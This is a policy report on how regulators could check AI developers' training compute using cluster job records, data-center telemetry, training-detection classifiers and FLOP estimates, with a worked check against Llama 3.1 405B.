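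The table gives the usual lifetimes. The figures for events and audit logs come from *kube-apiserver*, the Kubernetes 1.33 manual for the API server. The limit on finished pods comes from Red Hat's *How to modify kube-controller-manager argument terminated-pod-gc-threshold on OpenShift*. Prometheus is the monitoring database that most Kubernetes operators use.

| Record | What it holds | Lifetime by default |
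|---|---|---|
| Events | Short notices, such as the creation of a pod | 1 hour |
| Finished Jobs | Start and finish times, pods and GPUs requested | Until a person or an automatic rule deletes them |
| Finished pods | Node, program image, exit status | Until someone deletes them or their Job, or the cluster has more than 12,500 |
| Prometheus data | Regular measurements of pods and nodes | 15 days |
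| Audit log | Requests to the API server | No log file unless the operator sets one up |

A busy cluster can reach the limit of 12,500 pods quickly. One of Meta's research clusters ran about 7,200 jobs a day in 2024. At that rate, with one pod per job, Kubernetes would start deleting finished pods within two days. The Job objects could remain for months if nobody removed them.

Volcano, an add-on that gives Kubernetes better support for large batches of work, keeps records of finished jobs indefinitely unless the user sets a time limit. That makes it closer to Slurm, but anyone with the right permissions can delete these records at any time as part of normal work.

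### Audit logs, queues and cost tools

An audit log can fill much of the gap. It records who asked the API server to do what, and when. A pod's creation, its assignment to a node and the update that marks it as finished all pass through the API server, so a detailed log contains enough to reconstruct the pod's history. The operator chooses the level of detail. At the "metadata" level, the log records which user created which pod but omits the body of the request, which contains the number of GPUs.

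Security teams are the main users of these logs, and they work on shorter timescales than an investigation into a training run. STIG View's *The Kubernetes API Server audit log retention must be set*, a copy of an older US government security guide, requires operators to keep the log for at least 30 days. A developer could follow that rule and still have no audit log from a model it trained several months earlier. Logs may last longer on a managed cloud service. Google Cloud keeps its log of administrative actions, which includes changes to Kubernetes objects, for 400 days.

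Kueue is an add-on that holds Kubernetes jobs in a queue until there is room under a team's quota. For each job, it creates an object called a Workload, which contains the queue, the resources requested, and the times the job was admitted and finished. This is close to a Slurm record, but when someone deletes the job, Kubernetes normally deletes the Workload too. Kueue also uses the suspend function to start and stop jobs, so on a cluster where higher-priority jobs interrupt others, many Jobs will have a recorded start time later than when they first started.

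Cost tools are more promising, because finance departments want historical records. OpenCost, an open-source program, calculates the cost of each team's pods and reports GPU-hours by pod, team or any label that users attach. It can also export daily tables to permanent storage, so an operator that turned on the export two years ago would have two years of records that a regulator could use. OpenCost usually takes its data from Prometheus, however, so an operator that has only just turned on the export can look back about two weeks.

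### Work outside the records

On many clusters, an administrator can log in to a node and start a program by hand without the scheduler recording it. The operator can also withdraw 200 nodes from Slurm, use them for a month and put them back, and the job records will contain nothing about that use. The cluster report may show the nodes as down or leave them out of the total, and either would be a reason to ask questions.

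Long allocations leave a different kind of gap in the records. A research team may take 512 GPUs for three months as a single job and run its own small scheduler inside it. Ray, a popular program for distributing Python work, often runs this way. Slurm then has one record of about 1.1 million chip-hours, whether the team trained one model or tested 5,000 ideas, so the record gives only an upper bound on the size of any one run. Some compute providers, such as CoreWeave, offer a version of Slurm that runs on top of Kubernetes. Kubernetes then records little more than Slurm's own long-lived pods, so an investigator would have to ask for the Slurm database.

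Several of the largest developers have written their own schedulers. Google runs its clusters with an in-house system called Borg. Meta uses Slurm on its research clusters, but it trained the largest Llama 3 model, published in 2024, with an internal scheduler called MAST. The Chinese developer DeepSeek also built its own platform. These systems may keep better records than Slurm, and their owners need to know how their GPUs are used. But regulators have no public manual explaining which fields exist, what they mean or how long the company keeps the data.

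OpenAI described a Kubernetes cluster of 7,500 nodes in 2021. Anthropic appeared as a customer in Google's 2024 announcement of Kubernetes clusters of up to 65,000 nodes and in AWS's 2025 announcement of clusters of up to 100,000. If both companies still use Kubernetes this way, some of the most important training runs take place on a system that has no built-in, lasting record of jobs. Given what the chips cost, both companies surely keep such a record, but its contents would depend on what their engineers decided to build.

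### What published job records show

Operators rarely publish job records, but two studies from 2024 describe clusters for AI research in detail. Both are now out of date, since the clusters used Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020.

Kokolis and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, analyzed 11 months of Slurm data from two Meta clusters with about 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs. The data cover 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours. An outsider can check the GPU-hour total against the clusters' capacity. The two clusters had about 193 million GPU-hours available in that period, and the study reports that 83% of one cluster and 85% of the other was in use, or roughly 160 million GPU-hours.

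Most of the jobs were tiny, and over 40% used a single GPU, often to test code or evaluate a model. Jobs on 256 or more GPUs used 66% of GPU time on the larger cluster and 52% on the smaller one. Jobs on about 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1% of all jobs but used 12% of GPU time.

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) covers six months of 2023 at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops the InternLM models. The laboratory's two clusters, Seren and Kalos, had 4,704 GPUs in total. Seren ran on Slurm and Kalos on Kubernetes, so an operator can evidently get a good job history out of Kubernetes with some effort. Hu and colleagues released the job records with user names disguised.

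| Cluster | Kind of job | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalos | Pre-training | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| Kalos | Evaluation | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Seren | Pre-training | 0.9% | 69.5% |

This concentration helps a regulator with a small staff. On Kalos, a review of several hundred pre-training jobs would have covered nearly all the GPU time. The chip-hours left unexplained can be too few for a large training run. Suppose a developer uses 100 million H100 chip-hours in a year and can explain 94% of them. The other 6 million could not have produced a 10^26 FLOP model, which would take about 28 million chip-hours even at the H100's peak rate.

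Hu and colleagues sorted jobs by the division that ran them and by details such as the job's name. That works when nobody has a reason to mislead, but a regulator would do better to start with each job's size and duration, which users can't change by typing a different name.

Both studies also show how these records can mislead an analyst. In Shanghai, cancelled jobs were about 7% of the total but used over 60% of GPU resources, probably because engineers often stop a large run by hand once they have what they need or see a problem. An analyst who kept only the jobs marked "completed" would have excluded most of the training. At Meta, the expected time between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs was about 7.9 hours, or around 90 failures in a month. Meta's system automatically requeued jobs under the same number after hardware faults, so an analyst using Slurm's default output might see only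 the last few hours of a month's work. Meta also limited jobs to seven days, so any longer run was split into several jobs. Kokolis and colleagues had to group the jobs that belonged to the same task before they could study training runs.

In 2025, researchers at ByteDance reported on 3,079 training jobs from January to May 2024, each using at least 128 GPUs. Only about 110 of them (3.6%) used 5,000 or more. The traces that Alibaba released in 2025 cover 156 services that recommend products and other content to users. They are useful for research on inference but contain no large training runs.

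If all 150 million GPU-hours in the Meta data had run at the A100's peak rate, the two clusters would have performed about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 11 months. Training a single model at the American threshold would have taken well over half of that, so nothing in these records resembles the runs that the new state laws cover.

### Usage reports from physics sites

Physicists have sent job records to outside bodies for about two decades. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG) links around 170 computing centers in more than 40 countries to process data from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Each center pledges an amount of computing to the experiments every year. Public agencies pay for most of it, and their representatives regularly compare what the centers delivered with what they pledged. Many of the European centers also belong to EGI, a federation of public computing sites, and report through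 APEL, a system that the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in Britain developed.

At each site, an APEL program reads the logs of the local scheduler, which may be Slurm. It extracts each job's start and end times, the processor time it used and the number of processors. It then identifies the experiment by matching the job with the log of the gateway through which the job arrived. The site signs the records, or monthly summaries of them, with its digital certificate and sends them to a central database. APEL multiplies the hours by a benchmark score for the site's processors, because a faster processor does more work in an hour. The results appear on a public website by site, experiment and month.

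This is very close to what a regulator would want from AI clusters, and it works across schedulers, countries and institutions that have no common management. But a physics site wants credit for its work, so any cheating would probably be overreporting, while an AI developer near a legal threshold would gain by underreporting. The physics experience is therefore mostly evidence about honest mistakes rather than deliberate underreporting.

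Some of the mistakes were large. In the 2010s the experiments moved from jobs that used one processor core to jobs that used eight, but APEL's program recorded the number of cores only if the site switched on an option, and some sites had not. A ten-hour job on eight cores then counted as 10 core-hours instead of 80. Coordinators could identify these sites because the scheduler adds up processor time over all the cores. If the cores were busy 90% of the time, the job had 72 hours of processor time in 10 recorded core-hours, an impossible efficiency of 720%. The same check would be harder for GPUs under Slurm, because its GPU activity figures are optional and give peaks rather than running totals.

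APEL also compares the number of job records in a site's own database with the number that reached the center. If the site has 50,000 records for March and the center has 45,000, some records didn't arrive. The comparison can't detect jobs that the site never entered in its database. WLCG later began asking sites to review their totals each month and correct any errors.

The experiments also keep their own records of the computing they use. They usually send a site "pilot" jobs, which occupy some processors and then fetch tasks from the experiment's central queue. The site's scheduler records the pilot, and the experiment records the tasks run inside it. A pilot holds its processors while it waits for work and while it shuts down, so the site should count somewhat more time than the experiment. If the site counts less time, or far more, the two sides have reason to compare their logs. When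 a company trains models on its own cluster, there is no separate organization keeping a second record.

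## What does data-center monitoring add?

A bill and a Slurm record can show that one job held 2,048 GPUs for 30 days, but not whether the GPUs were busy. Data-center telemetry can usually show that. It can also help a regulator check which machines worked together and whether the work looked like training.

### What operators measure

The table gives typical practice. Most of these settings are the operator's choice, and operators seldom publish them.

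| Layer | What it measures | How often | Who can read it on a rented machine | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Activity of cores and memory, power, temperature | Every second to every minute | Whoever controls the operating system, often the tenant | Days to a year, depending on the monitoring database |
| Server management controller | Temperatures, fan speeds, power draw, hardware faults | Every few seconds to minutes | The provider | A short event log on the controller; the rest only if the provider stores it |
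| Network switches | Bytes through each port, or individual flows between machines | Seconds to minutes for port counts; continuously for flows | The provider | Flow records are bulky, so often briefly |
| Building | Electricity by rack, hall and site; coolant temperature and flow | Seconds to minutes; utility meters often every 15 or 30 minutes | Whoever runs the building, sometimes a landlord | Often years for energy totals, which support bills and planning |

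The usual tool for monitoring Nvidia chips is Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which reads counters built into the GPU. It takes one reading per second by default and can take up to ten per second, according to *Profiling*, a page of Nvidia's DCGM manual. DCGM needs administrator rights to read these counters. On many rented GPU machines, only the tenant has those rights, so the provider can see the readings only if the tenant shares them or the service includes the provider's own monitoring software.

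On many GPU servers, a provider can use the server management controller to tell roughly how hard a rented machine is working without the tenant's help. The controller is a small computer on the motherboard with its own network connection, and it works even when the main machine is off. It can read each GPU's temperature and power without going through the operating system. Providers normally keep tenants out of the controller, because someone with access could shut the machine down or replace its firmware. The building's meters give less detail, but a utility often holds a copy of the site's electricity use, which is useful for checking the other records.

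Storage limits how many detailed readings a data center can keep. Taking nine readings every second from each of 2,048 GPUs produces about 48 billion values in 30 days. Taking the same nine readings once a minute produces about 800 million. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, used the slower rate for four weeks of monitoring on a working cluster. Because Prometheus keeps data for only 15 days by default, a regulator who asks in June about a run in January may find only monthly averages, or nothing.

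### Were the allocated chips busy?

If the 30-day job crashed on the third day, the activity counters would fall to about zero and stay there. An analyst still has to choose the right counter. One measures the share of time that the GPU's main processing blocks had work assigned, so it counts a block as active even while the block waits for data from memory. The activity of the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, is a better guide to AI work.

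Even tensor activity can overstate utilization. Nvidia gives the output of a test program that only loaded the tensor cores of an A100. Tensor activity was about 93%, but the chip performed about 253 trillion operations per second, 81% of its peak of 312 trillion. Treating the 93% as utilization would therefore overestimate the compute by about 15%.

Averages also don't show how the work was spread across GPUs and time. Average tensor activity of 20% across a cluster over a month could mean that every GPU was busy for six days, or that a fifth of the GPUs were busy all month. The total compute is similar, but only the first is consistent with a single run on the whole cluster.

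DCGM can also report its measurements by job. According to Nvidia's *Feature Overview*, the operator sets the scheduler to notify DCGM when each job starts and stops, and DCGM then summarizes the job's energy use, power, memory and GPU activity. The summary includes averages, while Slurm's own GPU fields give only peaks. In the manual's sample, a process ran for 110 seconds, used 15,758 joules and kept the GPU 99% busy on average. The operator has to turn the feature on before a job begins, so a regulator can't get these summaries for past jobs that ran without it.

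Blank readings can have an innocent cause. Some of Nvidia's debugging tools need the same counters as DCGM, so engineers pause DCGM's collection while using those tools, and the activity readings for every GPU on the machine go blank. Debugging is a plausible reason for an hour of blanks on one machine, but a month of blanks on 256 machines would need explaining.

### Which machines worked together?

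GPUs that train a large model together must constantly exchange results, and traffic between machines passes through switches that the provider controls. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used this traffic to reconstruct training jobs on a platform whose operator could not see inside its tenants' machines. The researchers, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, wanted to know why jobs were running slowly. Tenants normally didn't share their settings, so the operator knew which machines each tenant had rented but not which of them were working on the same job.

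The switches copy parts of the network packets to a separate server, which records each data flow's start time, duration, size, and sending and receiving GPUs. LLMPrism first puts each GPU in its own group, then merges the groups of any two GPUs that exchange data. GPUs inside one machine can communicate without a switch, so a job may at first appear as several groups spread over the same machines. LLMPrism therefore also merges groups that occupy exactly the same machines.

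It then identifies how the job splits its work across GPUs. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next GPU, which produces small messages of equal size. In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different data and then synchronize at the end of each training step. This produces large bursts of varying size that mark the boundaries between steps.

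LLMPrism identified the jobs and their parallelism with 100% accuracy from one minute of traffic, and its timelines of training steps were accurate to within 0.3%. The platform has run it since October 2024 for hundreds of internal users and partner organizations, and one example covers 2,880 GPUs. For a regulator, these results are the best evidence that a provider can determine the size of a tenant's job without the scheduler's records, which the tenant may control.

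With this method, two separate jobs that share exactly the same machines would look like one. The platform was built for training, so the 100% figure means that LLMPrism grouped the GPUs correctly, but it isn't evidence that the method can tell training from inference. Flow records also reveal the number of machines and the type of parallelism, which tenants treat as confidential.

### Training or inference?

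Heim and colleagues expected frontier training in 2024 to be recognizable because it would use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Inference for the public tends to rise and fall with demand, and it has to send answers to users over the internet.

Heim and colleagues cited experiments on the MIT SuperCloud, a university computing cluster, as evidence that software can make such distinctions. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) used 3,430 deep-learning jobs labeled by hand. Each GPU supplied seven kinds of readings, including activity, memory, temperature and power. The researchers divided each job's readings into time windows, calculated the average and variation in each window, and trained standard classifiers on the results. The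 best classifiers identified the type of model with at least 95% accuracy, across ten model architectures by Heim and colleagues' count. The best accuracy from a short stretch of each job was 90%.

According to *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), the labeled jobs were all AI training jobs, so the classifiers learned to tell one kind of training from another, which is a different problem from the regulator's. The 95% figure may also overstate how well they did. Many jobs used several GPUs, giving 19,481 sets of readings in all, and the researchers seem to have divided these between training and testing the classifiers without keeping each job's readings together. A classifier could then have been tested on readings from one GPU after learning from those of another GPU in the same job.

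Heim and colleagues had their own reasons for doubting that such results would carry over to frontier clusters. Researchers in this field had mostly produced the labeled data by running the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software than real customers use. The experiments also covered few types and sizes of hardware. An error rate of 5% could be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

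Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether monitoring can tell training from other work, the distinction that matters to a regulator. Every second, they recorded nine basic readings, such as power, memory use and clock speed, which Nvidia's driver software supplies without slowing the work. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-center chip. The runs comprised 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

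Training should produce different readings from inference because it involves more computation. The model first processes the data, as it does in inference, and then calculates how to adjust each of its parameters, which takes about twice as much computation as the first step. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. But a snapshot of the chip is not enough to identify training. When Rahman and Tajdari compared how much calculation different programs did per byte moved from memory, 101 of 286 non-training configurations fell within the range for training. Their classifier instead uses changes in the readings over 30-second windows.

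Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognized 98.9% of training and wrongly labeled 3.06% of other work as training. Unlike the MIT researchers, Rahman and Tajdari kept all the readings from a run together when they divided the data. The classifier was still 97.6% accurate on ordinary programs excluded from its training data, and at least 99% accurate on excluded GPU models.

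They also tried to disguise training as other work. The original classifier missed many of these attempts. After retraining on examples, it caught nearly all the disguised runs that used several GPUs, including kinds it had not seen. The hardest cases were single-GPU runs designed by someone who had studied the classifier's inner workings, and it caught between 43% and 87% of new variants of these. A frontier developer can't train on one GPU, so the result for several GPUs matters more.

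All the experiments ran on single machines with at most eight GPUs, though, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many machines to be at least as distinctive, because of all the communication it needs. That seems likely, and Jiang and colleagues' traffic data support it, but nobody has published a test on a frontier cluster. Rahman and Tajdari also didn't test inference for many simultaneous users, which is how most large inference clusters operate. And they assumed that nobody had tampered with the readings, which an operator who controls the software could do unless the meters themselves are protected.

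Reinforcement learning complicates the use of any such classifier. A language model generates many answers, and the developer's software updates the model according to how well the answers scored. The chips that generate the answers are doing inference, and a good classifier would label them that way. A regulator who excluded everything labeled "inference" could therefore leave out a large part of a model's total under the state laws.

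### What a false-alarm rate of 3% means

Suppose a provider screens 10,000 jobs that customers have declared to be something other than training, and 10 of those declarations are false. If Rahman and Tajdari's rates held for whole jobs, the classifier would flag all or nearly all of the 10. It would also flag about 306 of the 9,990 honest ones:

9,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 306

Only about 3% of the 316 flagged jobs would be undeclared training. At one day per job, an investigator would need well over a working year to check them all.

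The true number could be much higher or lower, because the published rates appear to apply to 30-second windows. A job that runs for a day has 2,880 such windows, and at 3.06% about 88 of them would raise a false alarm. A provider that flagged any job with one suspicious window would flag almost everything. Flagging only jobs that looked like training most of the time would produce almost no false alarms if the errors were random, but they probably aren't, because an inference program that resembles training will keep resembling it all day. The false-alarm rate for whole jobs depends on how many such programs customers run, which nobody has measured on a commercial cloud.

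Setting a minimum job size helps more than improving the classifier. Most jobs on the research clusters described earlier used only a few GPUs and could not have produced a frontier model. If only 50 of the 10,000 jobs were large enough to matter, a 3% false-alarm rate would mean one or two false alarms. The provider can select the large jobs from bills and job records before it looks at any telemetry. It would have to treat small jobs that exchange data as one large job, and switch records are well suited to finding such groups.

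Heim and colleagues propose a similar sequence. The provider would list which of its hardware configurations can handle frontier training and ask the customers who use them what they intend to do. It would then check their answers with a classifier and look more closely where the classifier was unsure. A classifier's threshold can also be adjusted. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator looking for covert training might accept more false alarms, while a provider would want fewer, to avoid bothering its customers.

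### Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software

Until recently, each operator had to assemble its own system for collecting these readings. Nvidia now offers one, called Fleet Intelligence, free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-center GPUs. According to Nvidia's announcement of the general release, a small program installed on each machine sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can view them on a dashboard. The data include GPU activity, power, temperature, memory use and errors, along with details of the network and the machine. Early users included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

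By default, the agent sends data every minute and keeps a copy on the machine for 24 hours, according to Nvidia's *Configuration*. The cloud service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer changes that period, according to Nvidia's *Settings*. That is much longer than Prometheus's 15 days, and the service's copy is outside the operator's own data center. One reading a minute would show whether the chips were busy, but Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, as they built it, needs one every second.

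A customer's administrator can invite other organizations to see the customer's data. Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* describes one role for the customer's cloud provider and a "viewer" role for anyone else, which shows slightly less hardware detail. Nvidia designed the feature for technical support, but a developer could use it to give a regulator direct access to its own readings without new hardware.

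The owner can switch the software off. Nvidia's *Usage* describes a command that removes the agent's credentials, after which the agent sends nothing until someone enrolls the machine again. The owner can also stop the agent, make it write to local files, or turn off particular measurements. The sample configuration in Nvidia's manual turns off the component for DCGM's profiling counters, which include tensor activity. When Nvidia first announced the software, it said that the service was optional, that the software could not change how a GPU operates, and that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switches.

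Customers create the "compute zones" on the system's dashboard and assign machines to them, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, so a customer could assign a machine in one country to a zone named after another. TechSpot's report that the system shows where GPUs are physically located is therefore true only in a limited sense.

The agent also runs a daily integrity check that is harder to fake. The GPU describes its configuration and signs the description with a cryptographic key stored on the chip. A separate Nvidia service then compares this description with the expected values. The check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on older Hopper ones, such as the H100. The signature is good evidence that the GPU is genuine and its firmware unaltered. It doesn't cover the activity and power readings, which reach Nvidia through ordinary software on a machine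 the customer controls.

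## How do chip-hours become an estimate of training compute?

Bills, job records and telemetry can show how many chips a developer held, for how long and how busy they were. The legal thresholds count operations, so a regulator has to convert one into the other. The European Commission (2025) gives the usual formula in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*:

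C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds that they ran, H is the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the average utilization. N times L is the number of chip-hours if L is measured in hours instead.

| Term | Where a regulator can find it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| N, chips | Billing export, or the allocated-resources field in Slurm | Some records list machines, not chips |
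| L, time | Start and end times in the bill or job record | Includes idle time, and restarts can hide earlier attempts |
| H, peak rate | Manufacturer's datasheet, once the bill has identified the chip | Depends on the number format, which bills and job records don't show |
| U, utilization | Telemetry, or an assumption | Activity readings can overstate it |

The job that held 2,048 GPUs for 30 days used 1,474,560 chip-hours, or about 5.3 billion chip-seconds. If the GPUs were Nvidia H100s, each had a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, the figure the Commission uses. At that rate the job could have performed 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and at 40% utilization it would have performed 2.1 × 10^24. Both figures are below the European threshold of 10^25.

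If the number of chips changes during a run, the Commission's method is to calculate each period separately and add the results.

### Estimates from allocation and from measurement

Heim and colleagues distinguish two ways of getting values for the formula. A theoretical estimate uses the hardware the provider allocated to the customer, the time it was available and an assumed utilization. Billing data are enough for this. An empirical estimate uses measurements of what the hardware did, such as how active the chips' cores were.

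The theoretical and empirical estimates can differ widely. If the 30-day job crashed on the third day but its GPUs stayed allocated, a theoretical estimate at 40% utilization would still be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Telemetry would show about three days of activity, so the empirical estimate would be a tenth as large.

Where a provider can't read the chips' counters, Heim and colleagues suggest using the flow of data to and from a chip's memory, or the chip's power use, to help estimate the number of operations. Power use doesn't rise in proportion to performance, so the analyst would have to calibrate an estimate based on it for each type of chip.

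Heim and colleagues treat both kinds of estimate as upper bounds on any single workload. A theoretical estimate is a reliable upper bound only if the assumed utilization is high enough. If an analyst assumes 40%, a well-run job could exceed that utilization. To guarantee an upper bound, the analyst has to assume 100% utilization and use the peak rate for the fastest number format the chip supports.

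### A check against Llama 3.1 405B

Testing the formula requires a large model whose developer has published both its chip-hours and its design. Meta published both for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters that it released in July 2024. Developers of the much larger models released since then have generally disclosed less.

In the model card, a short description that accompanies the model, Meta (2024) reports 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. At the 16-bit peak:

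30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The other standard method ignores the hardware and counts the operations that the model's design requires. Training a language model on one token takes about six operations per parameter: two to process the token (the forward pass) and four to work out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass). Training compute is then roughly:

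C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The model card lists more than 15 trillion training tokens, so the total is at least 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

A regulator with only the chip-hours could not have ruled out a run above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The actual run used about 35% of the theoretical maximum compute, which was well below the threshold.

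| Method | Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Chip-hours at the 16-bit peak | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Chip-hours at 60% utilization | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 50% utilization | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 20% utilization | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Parameters and tokens, simple formula | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Parameters and tokens, detailed calculation | 4.06 × 10^25 |

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the detailed calculation. Its result is slightly higher than the simple formula's because the formula leaves out some of the computation that relates the words in a text to one another. That computation grows with the length of the text, and about 5% of Llama's training used very long texts.

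Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the normal range of utilization for training language models. At any utilization in that range, Llama's chip-hours imply training compute above the European threshold and below the American one. A regulator who knew that Meta had trained the model with 16-bit numbers could therefore have used the bill to classify it under both thresholds.

Meta's paper explains most of the gap between the maximum and the actual figure. Utilization was 38% to 43% while the model was training. The run also stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, mostly because of faults, and useful training took up a little over 90% of the elapsed time. Utilization of 41% for 90% of the time averages 37% over all the hours, which gives 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The close match with the detailed calculation is partly luck, since 90% is a minimum and it is unclear from the model card whether its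 GPU-hours include fine-tuning.

A cloud bill for Llama 3.1 would have covered all three models, whose training took 39.3 million GPU-hours in total, or up to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. It would also have included experiments and failed attempts.

The design method needs details that bills and job logs don't contain, such as the model's architecture and the size of its dataset. A regulator would have to get these from the developer, which may consider them more sensitive than its use of hardware. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. For a model that has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, the right number is 50 billion.

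When both methods are available, one can check the other. Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models. They suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer has broken the rules. That threshold seems far too loose, because a developer could report a fifth of its true compute and stay under it.

Without chip-hours, outside estimates are much less precise. For *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI had to estimate the training cost of Hailuo 02, a video model from the Chinese developer MiniMax. The estimate's 90% confidence interval ran from $5 million to $51 million.

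### The peak rate depends on the number format

Computers can store a number in fewer bits, which makes it less precise but lets chips process it faster. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers typically doubles a chip's peak rate, according to Erben and colleagues. Frontier developers mostly used 16-bit formats when they published their methods, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's newer chips also support 4-bit numbers.

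The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, which sets out the position of several leading AI developers, recommends the same. A developer that switches to 8-bit numbers can therefore perform about twice as many countable operations in each chip-hour. For the 30-day job on 2,048 H100s, the switch raises the theoretical maximum from 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP to about 1.05 × 10^25, just over the European threshold, without changing the bill or the Slurm record.

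An example from Heim and colleagues shows how much the choice of peak rate matters. They write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to perform 10^26 operations. With the 16-bit peak, the result is higher:

60,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

About 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10^26 FLOP, or about 19,000 at the 8-bit peak and the same utilization. A provider that checked closely only customers with at least 60,000 chips could therefore miss some who could cross the threshold in the same 90 days. Heim and colleagues don't state which peak rate or format they used, but their figures imply a peak of roughly 630 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

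Datasheets can lead to a similar error. Nvidia's chips can skip part of a calculation when half of the model's parameters are zero in a certain pattern, and the company lists a separate peak rate for this, twice the ordinary one. Few developers train this way, so an analyst who used the larger number by mistake would double the estimate.

A regulator would normally have to ask the developer for the number format or find it in the training code. One chip may also run programs in different formats, and the usual measure of how busy a GPU is doesn't distinguish between them. In that case, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate of the shortest format. This may overestimate the compute, which they consider acceptable for rules meant to catch risky models.

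### Why utilization varies

A chip falls short of its peak rate when it has to wait. Often it waits for data from its own memory, which can't supply numbers as fast as the cores can multiply them. Some calculations must also finish before others can start. In a large cluster, chips also wait for results from other machines.

The way a developer divides the work has a large effect. In pipeline parallelism, where groups of GPUs handle successive layers of the model, the last group has nothing to do at the beginning of a training step, and the first has nothing to do for part of the end. Meta's paper gives the ratio of waiting time to working time as:

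(G − 1) / (V × M)

G is the number of groups, V is the number of separate blocks of layers that each group holds, and M is the number of small batches of data that pass through in one step. Meta used 16 groups. If each held one block and 16 batches passed through, the ratio would be 15/16, and the GPUs would be idle for almost half of the step. Splitting each group's layers into four blocks would reduce the ratio to 15/64 and the idle time to about 19% of the step, but the cloud bill would list the same machines.

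Utilization also depends on the number of chips and the length of the training texts. For Llama 3.1 405B, it was 43% on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384, and it fell to 38% when Meta trained the model on very long texts. Midday heat slowed the chips slightly, so output varied by 1% to 2% over the day.

Those percentages apply only while a job is running. A bill also covers the hours when the job was down, so an analyst who applies a published utilization figure to all the billed hours will usually overestimate the compute. The Commission assumes 50% utilization in its worked examples for smaller models. Applying that assumption to Llama's chip-hours gives 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 45% more than Meta's figure.

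A regulator could ask the developer for its measured utilization, but would have trouble judging the answer. A low number might reflect poor engineering or an attempt to stay below a threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open research problem the underlying technical question of how to work out the best utilization a given workload could achieve on a given cluster.

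The Commission's rules allow for some of this uncertainty. A developer may use any method, provided that in its best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It must also document its assumptions. This margin matters near a threshold. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. The whole range falls below that threshold only if the reported figure is below about 7.7 × 10^24.

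### Work that the chips do twice

Chips often perform more operations than the model strictly needs. During the forward pass, each layer produces intermediate results that the backward pass will use later. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers can discard most of them and recalculate them during the backward pass. This technique is called gradient checkpointing or activation checkpointing.

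If a developer recalculates everything, each token goes through a second forward pass. This raises the number of operations per parameter for each token from six to eight, a third more, but produces the same trained model. A counter on the chip includes the extra operations. If such counters record 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a run with full recalculation, the same training without recalculation would have taken only 9 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold.

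Engineers therefore distinguish model FLOP utilization, which counts only the operations the model needs, from hardware FLOP utilization, which counts every operation the chip performs. Meta's 38% to 43% is model FLOP utilization. The two measures differ little for Llama, because Meta found enough memory to do its main training, on texts of about 8,000 tokens, without recalculation.

The Commission's guidelines do not require developers to count recalculated operations. The Frontier Model Forum also leaves them out, on the grounds that they save memory without making the model more capable. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting them, along with nearly all other compute a project uses.

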